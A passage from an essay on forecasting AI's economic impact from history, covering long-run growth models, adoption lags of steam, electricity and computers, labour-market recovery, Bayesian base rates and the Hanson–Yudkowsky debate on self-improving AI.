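Hanson, Kremer and Roodman all relied on estimates of how many people lived thousands of years ago, because nobody counted them at the time. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) reviewed six sets of long-run population estimates and described the method behind all of them as educated guesswork. One of the six is the 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, which all three researchers used. Different sources rarely disagree by more than 30%, but Roodman points out that their compilers copied and adjusted one another's figures, so the agreement is weak evidence that the figures are right.

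Estimates of ancient output also involve guesswork. The economic historian Brad DeLong, whose figures Hanson used, inferred early incomes from population growth rates, using a relationship between the two that he had observed in the 19th and early 20th centuries. DeLong calls the figures in one of his long-run tables "guesses".

The data are weakest for the hunting era. Hanson had only two estimates for the period before 10,000 BC, one of which was a population of half a million that he dated to 750,000 BC. Roodman checked the source and found that its stated population density and land area multiply to 9.65 million people, about 20 times as many. Its author, Kenneth Weiss, accepted that the paper probably contained a mistake. The larger figure would mean that more people were alive in 750,000 BC than in 10,000 BC, when Roodman's data imply a population of about four million. There would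 then have been no growth for most of the hunting era, and Hanson's doubling time of 224,000 years would make little sense. Hanson used that doubling time to calculate two of the three speed-ups behind his forecast.

Roodman's test with higher and lower estimates of ancient output gives some reassurance about his result. But he raised or lowered all the early figures together, in a smooth pattern, so the test doesn't cover separate errors at different dates, which could create a false acceleration or hide a real one.

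### One long trend or a single break

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel examined the evidence for continuous acceleration and found very little. As far as he could tell, Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC all came from one speculative paragraph in an older book. He agrees that growth sped up enormously around the Industrial Revolution, but he thinks the evidence fits a one-off transition at least as well as a trend that began thousands of years earlier.

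A long trend of acceleration is some reason to expect more of it, and a single break is a much weaker one. Garfinkel ran a regression on population data up to 1700 and got a range for *B* of about −0.2 to 0.5. The range includes zero, so the data are compatible with steady growth throughout the farming era. He didn't put much weight on this result either, because the data are so poor.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied in the comments. He accepted that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 are very unreliable, and that throwing them out removes one piece of evidence for continuous acceleration. He used a calculation to show how much depends on them. If output grew fivefold between AD 1 and 1700, the same growth rate over the previous 10,000 years would have increased it about 13,000-fold. That is far more than anyone thinks it grew, so growth must have sped up. But if the estimate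 for AD 1 is too low and output only doubled by 1500, the same reasoning gives a 100-fold increase, which is plausible without any acceleration.

Christiano still preferred continuous acceleration, for two reasons. First, three separate exponentials need more parameters. Hanson's preferred version has eight, while Roodman's model has four, including one for the size of the random shocks. A model with more parameters can fit almost any history better, so a good fit is weaker evidence for it. Second, Christiano said that three exponentials fit the data after 1500 terribly, because growth kept speeding up over those centuries instead of jumping from one steady rate to another. Hanson had to add either a fourth term or a special formula to account for this gradual change.

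AI Impacts provides some support for the second point. It looked for times when world output doubled about four times as fast as it ever had before. It found two apparent examples, both before 3000 BC, so the Industrial Revolution was not abrupt by this standard. The two early cases depend on the weakest data.

Garfinkel answered that there is no reason to expect a real transition to look like a neat sum of exponentials, especially as industry spread to different countries at different times. The data after 1500 are also less reliable than they look. As late as the 1970s, estimates of China's population at the time differed by up to 15%. Part of the growth after 1500 may also have come from potatoes and maize, which Europeans brought back from the Americas and which could have raised population without any general trend in innovation.

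More broadly, he expected a break because industrial societies differ from farming societies, where people relied on plants and animals for energy, most could not read, and almost nobody did organised research. Christiano replied that listing differences doesn't explain a sudden change, because if they arose independently, growth would speed up smoothly. Garfinkel thought the changes might have set one another off. In one account, trade raised English wages, high wages made labour-saving machines worthwhile, and cheap coal powered the machines.

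Neither convinced the other, and the data seem too poor to settle the argument. Christiano's point about parameters is a good reason to distrust Hanson's precise numbers, but a weaker reason to believe that one equation describes growth among foragers, farmers and factory workers, since a simple model can still be wrong. Garfinkel's alternative is easier to believe as history, but it gives no estimate of how likely another transition is.

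They also disagreed less about the forecast than about the history. Christiano said that historical extrapolation left him at "maybe, maybe not" on a further acceleration, and that he then looked at what was happening in technology. Cold Takes similarly argues that both readings make another acceleration plausible, but says there is no strong reason for growth modes to follow a regular pattern.

### The last two centuries

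A forecaster who uses only the period with good data gets a very different answer. Roodman notes that output per person in the United States has grown very steadily since 1820, by an average of 1.7% a year. Poorer countries have often grown faster, but mostly by catching up. It is reasonable to forecast from this record that world economic growth will settle at 2.5% a year or less as these countries catch up and population growth slows. At 2.5%, the world economy would be about seven times as large in 2100 as in 2019.

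Evidence from many countries and periods in *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) favours additive growth in productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. Under additive growth, productivity rises by a similar amount each year instead of a similar percentage. If it starts at 100 and gains 2 points a year, it grows by 2% at first but by only 1% once it reaches 200. The same modern history can therefore support a forecast of growth at a steady percentage rate or one of gradual slowing.

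Recent growth also allows a rough check on the long-run models. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is about 3.7% a year. In Hanson's preferred version, farming and industry have equal weight in 2020, so growth then should be the average of their two rates, or about 5.5%. For the continuous model, if we ignore chance and δ, the time left before infinity is

1 / (B × current growth rate)

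With a *B* of 0.55, an explosion in 2047 requires growth of about 6.5% in 2019. Using 3.7% instead moves the date to about 2068. Both models therefore imply that the economy should already be growing much faster than it is.

Coefficient Giving's *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Roodman's plain-language account of his work, replies that earlier slowdowns each ended in a burst of innovation. He also argues that steady growth is harder to explain than acceleration. Standard growth models produce steady growth only because economists assume that something, such as population or technology, grows at a steady rate. But population growth in the United States has fallen to about a quarter of its rate in the 1820s. If nobody knows why economic growth has been steady, it is hard to be sure that it will stay steady, though two centuries of steady growth are still some evidence that it will.

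### Years or doublings

Forecasters who agree that there have been two transitions, to farming and to industry, must still decide how to count the time between them. Two transitions in two million years is a rate of one per million years, which gives a 0.007% chance of another by 2100.

Christiano would count doublings of the economy instead, because he thinks the wait for the next acceleration depends on how fast the economy is growing. Hanson's preferred version, extended to 2019, has two accelerations in about 27 doublings, or a chance of roughly 7% per doubling. If output keeps doubling every 20 years, there will be nearly four more doublings by 2100, which gives about a 25% chance of another acceleration.

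That is more than 3,000 times the estimate based on years, though both use the same two events. Counting doublings seems more sensible, since far more people invent things each year now than in the Stone Age. But it assumes that economic activity causes transitions, which is part of what Garfinkel and Christiano disagree about.

The choice of period has an equally large effect. Data since 1820 point to growth of 2.5% a year or less, while data since 10,000 BC can lead to a forecast of explosive growth in the middle of this century. The modern figures are far more accurate and are clearly the better guide for the next few years. But they all come from after the last transition began, so they show how steady growth has been since then but very little about how often periods of steady growth end. Only the older record includes a complete change from one pace of growth to another, and most of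 its figures are guesses.

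## Arguing from steam, electricity and computers to AI

Most AI forecasts cover the next few decades, and forecasters usually draw on the well-documented technologies of the last two centuries. Two arguments from steam, electricity and computers are especially common. One is that AI's effects will come slowly, because earlier general-purpose technologies took decades to raise productivity. The other is that work will recover from AI, because it recovered from every earlier technology.

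### Decades before the payoff

The argument for slow effects has three premises:

1. Steam, electricity and computers each took decades to raise productivity noticeably.
2. They took so long because people had to reorganise work around them.
3. People will have to reorganise work around AI too, and will need about as long.

The first premise has good support. James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769, but Crafts found that steam added little to British productivity growth until after 1830. For electricity, the standard account is *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) by the economic historian Paul David. Power stations opened in New York and London in 1882, but in 1900 electric motors provided less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. Factory productivity surged only in the 1920s.

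David wrote about electricity to explain the Solow paradox, named after the economist Robert Solow, who remarked in 1987 that people could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. American productivity growth picked up around 1995.

The length of each delay depends on when the count starts:

| Technology | Start of the count | Clear rise in productivity | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
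| Steam | 1712, Newcomen's engine | After 1830 | About 120 years |
| Steam | 1769, Watt's patent | After 1830 | About 60 years |
| Electricity | 1882, first public power stations | 1920s | About 40 years |
| Computers | 1951, first commercial computers | From 1995 | About 45 years |
| Computers | 1971, first microprocessor | From 1995 | About 25 years |

Dating steam from Watt and computers from the microprocessor gives delays of 60, 40 and 25 years for steam, electricity and computers, a pattern that can be extended to about 15 years for AI. Dating steam from Newcomen and computers from the first commercial machines makes the delay for computers slightly longer than for electricity, so there is no pattern to extend. AI's starting date is just as uncertain. A 40-year delay would end in 2062 if it began with ChatGPT in 2022, but would have ended in 1996 if it began with the Dartmouth conference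 of 1956.

Crafts doubts that computers were slow to raise growth. Even before 1995, they were adding more to American growth each year than steam had added to British growth in its best decades. He thinks the Solow paradox arose largely because people had expected too much.

The second premise fits electricity best. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a long shaft, and belts carried power from the shaft to the machines. Owners at first put a big electric motor where the engine had been and kept the shafts and belts. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor, because they could then use single-storey buildings and arrange the machines in the order of the work. According to *AI adoption*, an article by the software company Cutover, this approach took thirty years to become standard, and electricity did not reach 75% of manufacturing power until 1929. Many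 owners had good reason to wait, since their old mills still worked.

Steam was slow for a different reason. Early engines burned so much coal that many mill owners did better with water wheels, and steam became a major source of growth only after engineers developed efficient high-pressure engines. Computers had both problems, because they were expensive for decades and firms had to learn to organise work around them.

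If AI is like steam, and the main obstacle is that the technology isn't good enough yet, rapid technical progress will shorten the delay. If AI is like electricity, better models may hardly shorten it.

### How quickly technologies arrive

Economists have also measured adoption delays for many more technologies than these three. Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that countries adopted them an average of 45 years after their invention, with shorter lags for newer technologies. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026), in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, extended this work to 31 technologies in 139 countries and found an average lag of 41 years. The table below shows some of their estimates, and its last column leaves out the fastest and slowest tenth of countries.

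| Technology | Invention | Average lag (years) | Range across most countries (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 119 | 32–180 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 | 19–71 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 | 12–66 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 | 39–65 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 11–17 |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 | 36–38 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 1–9 |

Adoption lags have clearly shortened, although solar power and electric cars show that a recent technology can still spread slowly. Fink and colleagues fitted a trend line in which the typical lag halves about every 62 years. Extending that line to a technology invented in 2022 gives a lag of about eight years. But their separate lines for advanced and developing economies cross around 1980. After that date, the lines imply that developing economies get new technologies first, which is a good reason not to extend them.

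These figures can't refute the argument for slow effects, because they measure when a technology arrives in a country, not when it raises productivity. Electricity arrived in American cities in 1882, almost as soon as anyone could supply it, but factory productivity didn't surge until about 40 years later.

Technologies that arrived sooner have not always been used more heavily either. Developing economies use technologies about 53% as intensively as advanced economies do. Among technologies invented before 1990, this gap was wider for the newer ones, even though they arrived sooner. The gap closes for mobile networks, but those data include everyone within reach of a signal, whether or not they use it.

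### AI as normal technology

The best-known case for slow effects is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies too, and they expect AI to transform the economy and society over several decades. They reject the idea of AI as something like a new species, which might become superintelligent and determine its own future. They present their forecast as the median outcome and attach no probabilities to it.

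They argue that a new AI method has to pass through several stages before it affects the economy. In a 2025 talk at a World Bank conference, Narayanan listed four, with limits on the speed of each:

- **Invention** of methods such as large language models. Researchers tend to crowd into the same few ideas.
- **Innovation**, which turns methods into products. A model that can do a task may not do it reliably enough to sell.
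- **Early adoption** by individuals, who need time to learn, and who have to be careful where mistakes are dangerous.
- **Adaptation** by organisations and governments, which have to change business models, laws and norms.

On this view, faster technical progress does little to speed up the later stages. In a guide to the essay in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of air traffic control, which still relies on mid-20th-century technology despite the enormous cost of not modernising. They also observe that AI is entering a world that already has a lot of technology and regulation. The parts of a job that AI can speed up are often not the bottlenecks.

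Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that people shouldn't find their view more convincing after a disappointing new model, or less convincing after a breakthrough. In Bayesian terms, they think news about models has a likelihood ratio close to 1. This is consistent, but any test of their view must then use other evidence, such as data on how firms organise their work.

They concede that they may be wrong, especially if AI systems learn to improve themselves. If they are wrong, they expect to be completely rather than slightly wrong, because people who expect rapid transformation have a different account of how technology affects society, and mixing the two accounts is incoherent. A forecaster can still give one account a probability of 70% and the other 30%. But if the first implies a transformation in 2030 and the second in 2060, the weighted average is 2039, which neither account supports.

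Their position has since developed. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) chart how seriously people take AI's potential to transform society against how seriously they take the bottlenecks that limit its effects. Many heads of AI companies, and some of their fiercest critics, score high on the first and low on the second. People who want technology to fit around existing professions and institutions do the opposite. Kapoor and colleagues aim to take both seriously. They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think human and organisational change will do more to determine how quickly its effects arrive.

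Kapoor and colleagues illustrate this with medicine. Some people expect superintelligent AI to cure nearly all diseases rapidly. A sceptic might answer that the bottleneck is clinical trials, which take years, rather than drug discovery. Kapoor and colleagues agree about the bottleneck, but ask whether regulators and researchers could make trials faster. This weakens the historical argument, because if governments and firms can shorten the delay by reforming themselves, the 40 years that electricity took are not a fixed property of general-purpose technologies.

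Another weakness of the third premise is that AI may be easier to adopt than electricity was. Electric motors could not redesign factories, but AI systems can already write much of the software a firm needs to connect them to its records, and can help managers plan new ways of working. Some of the delay with electricity also came from building power lines and waiting for old mills to wear out, whereas AI reaches most offices through existing computers and networks. Drugs must still go through clinical trials, and departments must still be persuaded to merge, so the delay might shrink a great deal in software firms and very little in hospitals.

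### A billion users

ChatGPT's rapid adoption looks like a counterexample to the argument that new technologies take effect slowly. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* says it reached 100 million users within two months, years faster than Instagram or Netflix. WIPO's *World Intellectual Property Report 2026* contrasts it with the telegraph, which took decades to spread around the world. ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in 2023 and over 800 million in October 2025. In its recap of a September 2026 conference, OpenAI put the weekly users of all its products at 1.2 billion.

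Narayanan and Kapoor argue in AI as Normal Technology that ChatGPT's first two months show only how many curious people will try a free product. They also consider comparisons with Instagram and Netflix unfair, because a social network is not much use until other people join it, and Netflix started with a limited catalogue and a subscription fee. They add that ChatGPT's growth then slowed, from 100 million to 200 million users in a year. The number of users has since grown to several times 200 million, which weakens that last point.

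They argue more convincingly that the number of users doesn't show how much people use AI, or for what. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users used them on a given day. In surveys by the American Medical Association, the share of doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024.

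Narayanan cites an estimate that 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. If AI makes each of those hours a quarter more productive, it would raise labour productivity by between 0.125% and 0.875%. If people used AI for half of all working hours with the same benefit, the gain would be 12.5%. Spread over ten years, this would add about 1.2 percentage points to annual growth, but over 40 years only about 0.3 points. The same technology could therefore produce a boom or a barely visible improvement, depending on how quickly workplaces reorganise to use it.

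Use of generative AI has continued to spread. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* puts self-reported use in the United States, at work or at home, at 62% in May 2026. Firms have moved more slowly. Conversable Economist's *How Much Are US Firms Using AI Tools* (2025) found that adoption by American firms was lower than the talk about AI would suggest. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds measurable productivity gains in narrow tasks, but describes the evidence for whole economies as early and mixed.

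These results are what we would expect if AI's economic effects are slow to arrive, but they are only weak evidence for that so far. Someone who expects AI to transform the economy by 2035 would also expect individuals to adopt it before firms reorganise, and would expect economic data to be mixed in the first few years. The two forecasts will differ more clearly once firms have had several years to reorganise their work around AI.

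### Whether work will recover

The argument about jobs starts from the claim that no technological revolution has lastingly reduced overall demand for human labour. An *Economist* article that Mint carried in 2026 makes this claim about all of modern history. A count of so few cases is weak evidence on its own. The argument is more persuasive when it explains why work recovered.

Economists usually explain technology's effect on employment in terms of tasks. A job is a bundle of tasks, and a machine takes over some of them. This directly reduces the demand for labour, but two other effects increase it. Cheaper production lets people buy more, including more of what other workers make. New technology also creates tasks that nobody did before, such as repairing cars or designing websites. The share of American workers in agriculture fell from about 40% in 1900 to about 2% in 2000 without lasting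 mass unemployment. The economist David Autor and his colleagues estimate that about 60% of American workers in 2018 had kinds of jobs that did not exist in 1940.

This claim is about total demand for labour in the long run, so many workers can do badly even if it is true. The main historical example is the Engels' pause, named after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English factory workers in 1845. The economic historian Robert Allen estimated in 2009 that British output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%. Wages then caught up, rising faster than output per worker for the rest of the century. On these figures, many people spent their whole working lives in an economy growing much faster than their pay.

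Historians disagree about how much of this gap to blame on technology. Some wage series show faster growth than Allen's. In *Slow real wage growth during the Industrial Revolution* (2022), Crafts agrees that output per worker grew faster than what workers could buy with their wages, but he finds that labour's share of national income changed little. This is possible because the prices of food and other things workers bought did not move in line with the prices of what they produced. Crafts concludes that the Industrial Revolution is not a case in which rapid labour-saving technology seriously cut labour's share.

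Because of research like this, the *Economist* article could say that historians now play down the pause. This research makes the Industrial Revolution a less alarming guide to AI, but also a less informative one, because on Crafts's account productivity grew too slowly to show how very rapid automation affects wages.

A more serious problem for the argument is that AI might do the new tasks as well as the old ones. In every earlier revolution, people were the only available workers for most new tasks, because a loom could not learn to repair looms. Suppose, with invented figures, that AI takes over 30 of every 100 hours of work. If people do all the new tasks, 30 hours of new tasks are enough to replace the lost work. If AI does a share *s* of the new tasks, the amount needed is

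new tasks needed = hours lost / (1 − s)

The economy needs 60 hours of new tasks if AI does half of them, and 300 hours, three times all the original work, if AI does 90%. The historical record comes entirely from cases in which *s*, the share of new tasks done by the technology, was low, so we can't learn from it what happens when *s* is high.

Working horses are a well-known example of how arguing from past revolutions could go wrong. In *What times are these?*, a newsletter from June 2026, the historian Adam Tooze asks whether we are the horses. Railways increased the demand for horses in Britain for much of the 19th century, because people and goods had to get to and from the stations. Someone writing in 1900 could have said that no transport revolution had ever lastingly reduced the demand for horses. Then motor vehicles took over the short journeys too, and there was little other work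 for horses to do.

Unlike horses, people own property, vote, and often prefer to deal with other people, which might protect them. They can also learn new tasks, though this helps less if AI learns them faster. Economists add that even if AI could do everything better than people, people would still have work as long as there were not enough AI systems to do all of it. That would not guarantee a decent wage, because employers would not pay a person much more than the cost of having AI do the same job.

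Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep control of AI and to spend a growing share of their working time specifying what it should do and checking the results. Narayanan compares this with the Industrial Revolution, when work also changed almost completely. He also cites radiology. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said medical schools should stop training radiologists because AI would clearly outperform them within five years. The number of radiologists in the United States is now expected to grow for decades. Narayanan doesn't think this is because they still outperform AI at some identifiable task, and suggests that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks.

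The failed forecast about radiologists is a useful warning against predicting job losses directly from AI's test results. But radiology is only one profession, with strict licensing and growing demand for scans, and people remember the forecast because it failed so publicly. Current employment data are also ambiguous. According to the *Economist* article, employment in rich countries is near a record high, but graduates, especially programmers, are struggling to find jobs. Stanford HAI sees signs that AI is mainly affecting the youngest workers in the occupations most exposed to it. This could be the start of a lasting decline or a temporary disruption like those in earlier revolutions.

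### Which episode to remember

Both arguments rely on a few familiar stories, and other episodes from the same two centuries suggest different forecasts. The economist Paul Krugman (2026), in *AI and the Pitfalls of Innovation*, accepts that electrification is a good comparison, since it helped economists understand why computers took so long to raise productivity. He asks people to give equal weight to two other episodes, the productivity boom after the Second World War and the computer-driven boom of the 1990s and 2000s.

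The computer boom lasted only about a decade. American output per hour grew by roughly 1.5% a year from the mid-1970s to the mid-1990s, about 3% a year for the next decade, and then about 1.5% again. The extra 1.5 points a year left output per hour about 16% higher after ten years than it would have been. If the boom had lasted 30 years, the gain would have been 56%. Someone who compares AI with electricity expects a large gain after a long wait, while someone who compares it with computers might expect a long wait for a modest one.

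*The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes innovations that raise productivity growth only while they are spreading from those with longer-lasting effects. The second group includes general-purpose technologies and new methods of invention, which last longer because they lead to further innovations. Most economists count computers as a general-purpose technology, but the productivity boom they brought faded after about ten years, so putting AI in this category doesn't guarantee a long boom.

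Krugman says that radical new technologies did not drive the postwar boom. If he is right, one of the fastest periods of productivity growth on record is missing from every list of technological revolutions, and a forecaster who studies only those lists will exaggerate how much growth depends on such revolutions. The boom may instead have been a late effect of electricity and the combustion engine, as suburbs, motorways and household appliances spread. In that case, electricity's effects were larger than they appear in the 1920s figures and took even longer to arrive.

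Krugman (2026) says in *The Economics of Technological Change* that we can't use the history of technology to predict what will happen next, but that it gives context for any proposed scenario. The evidence supports this modest claim. Anyone who predicts that AI will double productivity within five years should explain why the delays that held back electricity and computers won't apply to AI.

### Comforting and alarming comparisons

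People may also choose a historical comparison because they like how the story ended. Tooze (2026), in *Against historic normalization*, argues that people who feel uncertain often turn to history and find a story with a reassuring conclusion, which they usually leave unstated. For example, people who warn of a new fascism invoke a movement that lost, and people who warn of a new Cold War invoke a conflict that the world survived. He also rejects the popular comparison between AI and the Manhattan Project, because the American government could have stopped building the atomic bomb without causing a stock market crash, whereas investors now have enormous sums at stake in AI.

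Tooze does not discuss steam or electricity in that article, but his criticism fits arguments based on them well. Both arguments in this section reach comforting conclusions, with work for everyone and plenty of time to adapt. The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, suspects that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is popular mainly because people, herself included, would like it to be true.

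If people would repeat comforting comparisons with past technologies whether or not AI was dangerous, hearing many of them should not make anyone more confident that AI is safe. But a motive for believing a comparison is not evidence against it, and electricity did take about 40 years to transform factories.

The same criticism applies to alarming comparisons, because people have reasons to prefer those too. The *Economist* article points out that the heads of AI companies benefit from making their products sound disruptive. Writers attract more readers with the fate of horses than with the slow rebuilding of factories, and campaigners may think it safer to frighten people too much than too little.

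Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that people who disagree about whether AI will transform society disagree mostly about how to read the history of technology, and over what period, rather than about technical facts. Temperament may also matter. They report that Hinton, who has warned that AI could cause human extinction, attributes the difference between optimists and pessimists to mood and describes himself as mildly depressed.

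Dramatic forecasts based on history have also failed before. Fisher and Severini describe how the American historian Henry Adams used the growth of coal mining as a model for technological progress in general. In 1909 he predicted that progress would become practically infinite by 2025 at the latest.

Tooze suggests taking seriously the possibility that our situation has no precedent. He may be right, but people can be drawn to that idea for bad reasons, since it makes their own time uniquely important. It also gives a forecaster no numbers to start from.

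A forecaster can reduce this bias by deciding which features of AI make a past episode relevant before considering how the episode ended. The forecaster might still choose electricity or the horse as the analogy, but the appeal of the ending would influence the choice less.

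## When evidence about the present should outweigh the record

Besides the historical record, forecasters also have evidence about AI itself, such as how fast it is improving and what people use it for. Bayes' rule shows how strong this evidence must be to overturn a forecast based on history. If the history is short, the evidence doesn't have to be very strong.

### How much evidence it takes

If none of *n* past revolutions caused lasting mass unemployment, Laplace's rule gives a 1 in *n* + 2 chance that the next one will, or odds of 1 to *n* + 1. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of *n* + 1 therefore raises the forecast to 50%.

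| Past cases, none with the outcome | Starting probability | Likelihood ratio needed to reach 50% | Needed to reach 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 in 7 | 6 | 54 |
| 24 | 1 in 26 | 25 | 225 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,002 | 1,001 | 9,009 |

A positive result from a medical test that detects 90% of cases of a disease and wrongly flags 15% of healthy people has a likelihood ratio of 6. That is useful evidence, but most doctors would want a second test before operating. For a ratio of 1,001, the test would have to flag fewer than one healthy person in a thousand. Several weaker pieces of evidence can also be strong together, because the ratios of independent pieces multiply. Two pieces with a ratio of 2.5 each would raise a forecaster's probability from 1 in 7 to just over 50%.

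Evidence about the present can easily outweigh a short record because a short record can't justify a very low starting probability. The number of cases makes no other difference. If 1,000 of 7,000 revolutions had caused mass unemployment, the starting probability would again be about 1 in 7, and the same evidence would change it by the same amount.

This also makes forecasts more sensitive to mistakes in judging the evidence. In the textbook example, a historian could in principle have counted how many successful and failed teams had lost their official, but nobody can count how often high test scores came before mass unemployment, so any likelihood ratio for AI is a judgment. If a forecaster judges a ratio to be 6 when it is really 2, a starting probability of 1 in 7 leads to a forecast of 50% instead of 25%. With a starting probability of 1 in 1,002, both forecasts stay below 1%.

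### When AI may not belong with the past cases

The starting probabilities in the table assume that AI is one more case of the same kind. A forecaster who doubts this can put a number on the doubt:

P = w × r + (1 − w) × q

Here *w* is the probability that AI belongs with the past cases, *r* is their base rate, and *q* is the forecaster's estimate if it does not. Suppose *w* is 80%, *r* is 4% (from 24 revolutions without mass unemployment) and *q* is 60%. Then *P* is 3.2% + 12%, or about 15%.

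So 12 of the 15 points come from *q*, which doesn't depend on the historical record. If historians discovered 200 more revolutions without mass unemployment, *r* would fall to about 0.4%, but the forecast would fall only to about 12%. The forecaster would do better to improve the estimate of *q* than to collect more history. Doubt about membership doesn't always raise the forecast, though. If *q* were 1%, the forecast would be 3.4%, slightly below the base rate.

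Even people who rely heavily on history can have a lot of this doubt. Yudkowsky once asked Hanson how surprised he would be if his series of growth modes didn't continue. Hanson said the probability of that was between a quarter and a half. If we treat that as a *w* of 75% or 50% and keep the other figures, the forecast becomes 18% or 32%.

A forecaster using this formula can easily count the same evidence twice, once in *w* and once in *q*. Suppose AI systems improve very quickly, and the forecaster thinks this is three times as probable if AI doesn't belong with past technologies as it is if AI does. Then *w* falls from 80% to 57%, and the forecast rises from 15% to 28%. The factor of three applies only to whether AI belongs with past technologies. The forecaster should raise *q* only if, among the futures in which AI is different, rapid progress is more common in those that end in mass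 unemployment. Applying the same factor to *q* by mistake would raise it from 60% to 82%, and the forecast to 37%.

### What would show a break

Statisticians call a change in the process that produced a record a structural break. After one, the record misleads, however long it is.

For decades, each generation of computer processors ran a sequence of instructions faster than the last, so a forecaster in 2003 would have had a long record of improvement to extrapolate. Engineers had been able to raise speeds without overheating the chip by making transistors smaller, but the trend ended around 2004 because very small transistors leaked too much current.

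*Model Combination and Adjustment* presents the end of the trend in chip speeds as a case where an inside view beat the outside view. A researcher who later went through the chip industry's forecasts reported a more mixed picture in the comments. Engineers had identified the leakage problems well in advance and were about right on when they would become serious. But they warned only that the trend might end, and the researcher found nobody who had predicted that it would. The industry's published targets for chip speed stayed far too high until 2007. Because engineers understood the mechanism, they could see where the trend was vulnerable, but they couldn't tell whether someone would find a way round the problem.

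For AI, the equivalent is to ask what produced each part of the historical record and whether it is still there:

| Past pattern | What probably produced it | What would show that it is missing | Impressive, but weak evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work recovered | People did most of the new tasks | Firms give most new tasks to AI | AI passes professional exams |
| Productivity took decades to rise | People had to reorganise work | AI does much of the reorganising, and firms change within months | A billion people use AI |
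| Growth settled at a steady pace | People did the inventing, and their number grew slowly | Research keeps speeding up without more researchers | AI makes a famous discovery |

A technology can astonish people and still leave all three mechanisms in place. Nuclear weapons did not change them, because people still designed each new bomb and did the world's other work.

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, argues for a break of the third kind. The group expects AI to enter a loop of self-improvement within the next two to ten years and emerge so capable that today's arguments about what AI can't do will no longer matter. This is the right kind of argument for setting history aside, because it identifies a specific mechanism that would disappear. It still needs evidence that the loop is forming and that nothing else will slow it down.

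### Yudkowsky and Hanson on new situations

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about such a loop in late 2008, in blog posts later collected as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Hanson saw a less than 1% chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He thought Yudkowsky put the chance above 10%.

Yudkowsky objected to extending historical trends because AI might replace their causes. One of his examples was Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips, which was produced by human engineers whose brains ran at the same speed the whole time. He argued that if machines that thought a million times faster took over the engineering, chips should improve faster than the historical trend. He would not say how much faster, and he trusted such reasoning only when nearly all the considerations pointed the same way.

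Hanson thought such theories were too easy to invent, so he wanted people to test a new idea on familiar cases, where there is plenty of evidence, before applying it to something remote. He tested the idea of a self-improvement loop this way. In the 1960s the engineer Douglas Engelbart set out to build computer tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, years ahead of nearly everyone else. Hanson thought that if such loops could make a small group overwhelmingly powerful, this one had a good chance of doing so. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up. Hanson concluded that useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community.

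Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's tools weren't a fair test because they had contributed too little to their own improvement. He also asked how anyone could have forecast the effects of human intelligence using only ideas tested before there were humans. Hanson conceded that an observer at the time might not have had enough evidence to do a decent job. His rule would therefore have failed for at least one event in his own series.

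Another weakness of the rule is that acceptance by experts is only a rough substitute for a test against data. In a later post, *Vet Abstractions*, Hanson says his main criticism of AI risk discussions is that they rely on untested ideas, and he praises academics for being pickier. A reader replied that doctors before the 20th century were also a respected community with shared ideas, most of which were wrong.

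Yudkowsky's approach is at least as easy to abuse, and he wrote a dialogue about this, *The Outside View's Domain*. His version of Plato argues that life must follow death because waking follows sleep, and treats every objection as special pleading, like that of managers who insist their software project is different. The other speaker asks why life should resemble sleep and not a candle, which burns out and stays out. They can't settle this by comparing surface similarities, but if they argued about what happens inside a living body, they could at least look for evidence. Plato ends with the good point that two people who agree about a mechanism may both be wrong.

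For AI, these positions are closer than they were in 2008. Nobody could then observe AI systems doing AI research, so Yudkowsky's loop was an untested idea about a remote situation. Companies now measure how much their AI systems speed up their own research, which is the sort of nearby test Hanson asked for.

### How wild is too wild

Many people reject forecasts of a break before looking at any such measurements, because the conclusion sounds absurd. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky (2021), then co-head of Open Philanthropy, takes this reaction seriously and says he shared it at first. He thinks people who react this way usually have in mind a simple comparison that makes the claim very improbable. For example, when a founder says their startup will be the next Google, a listener may find no flaw in the plan but still know that almost no startups become Google.

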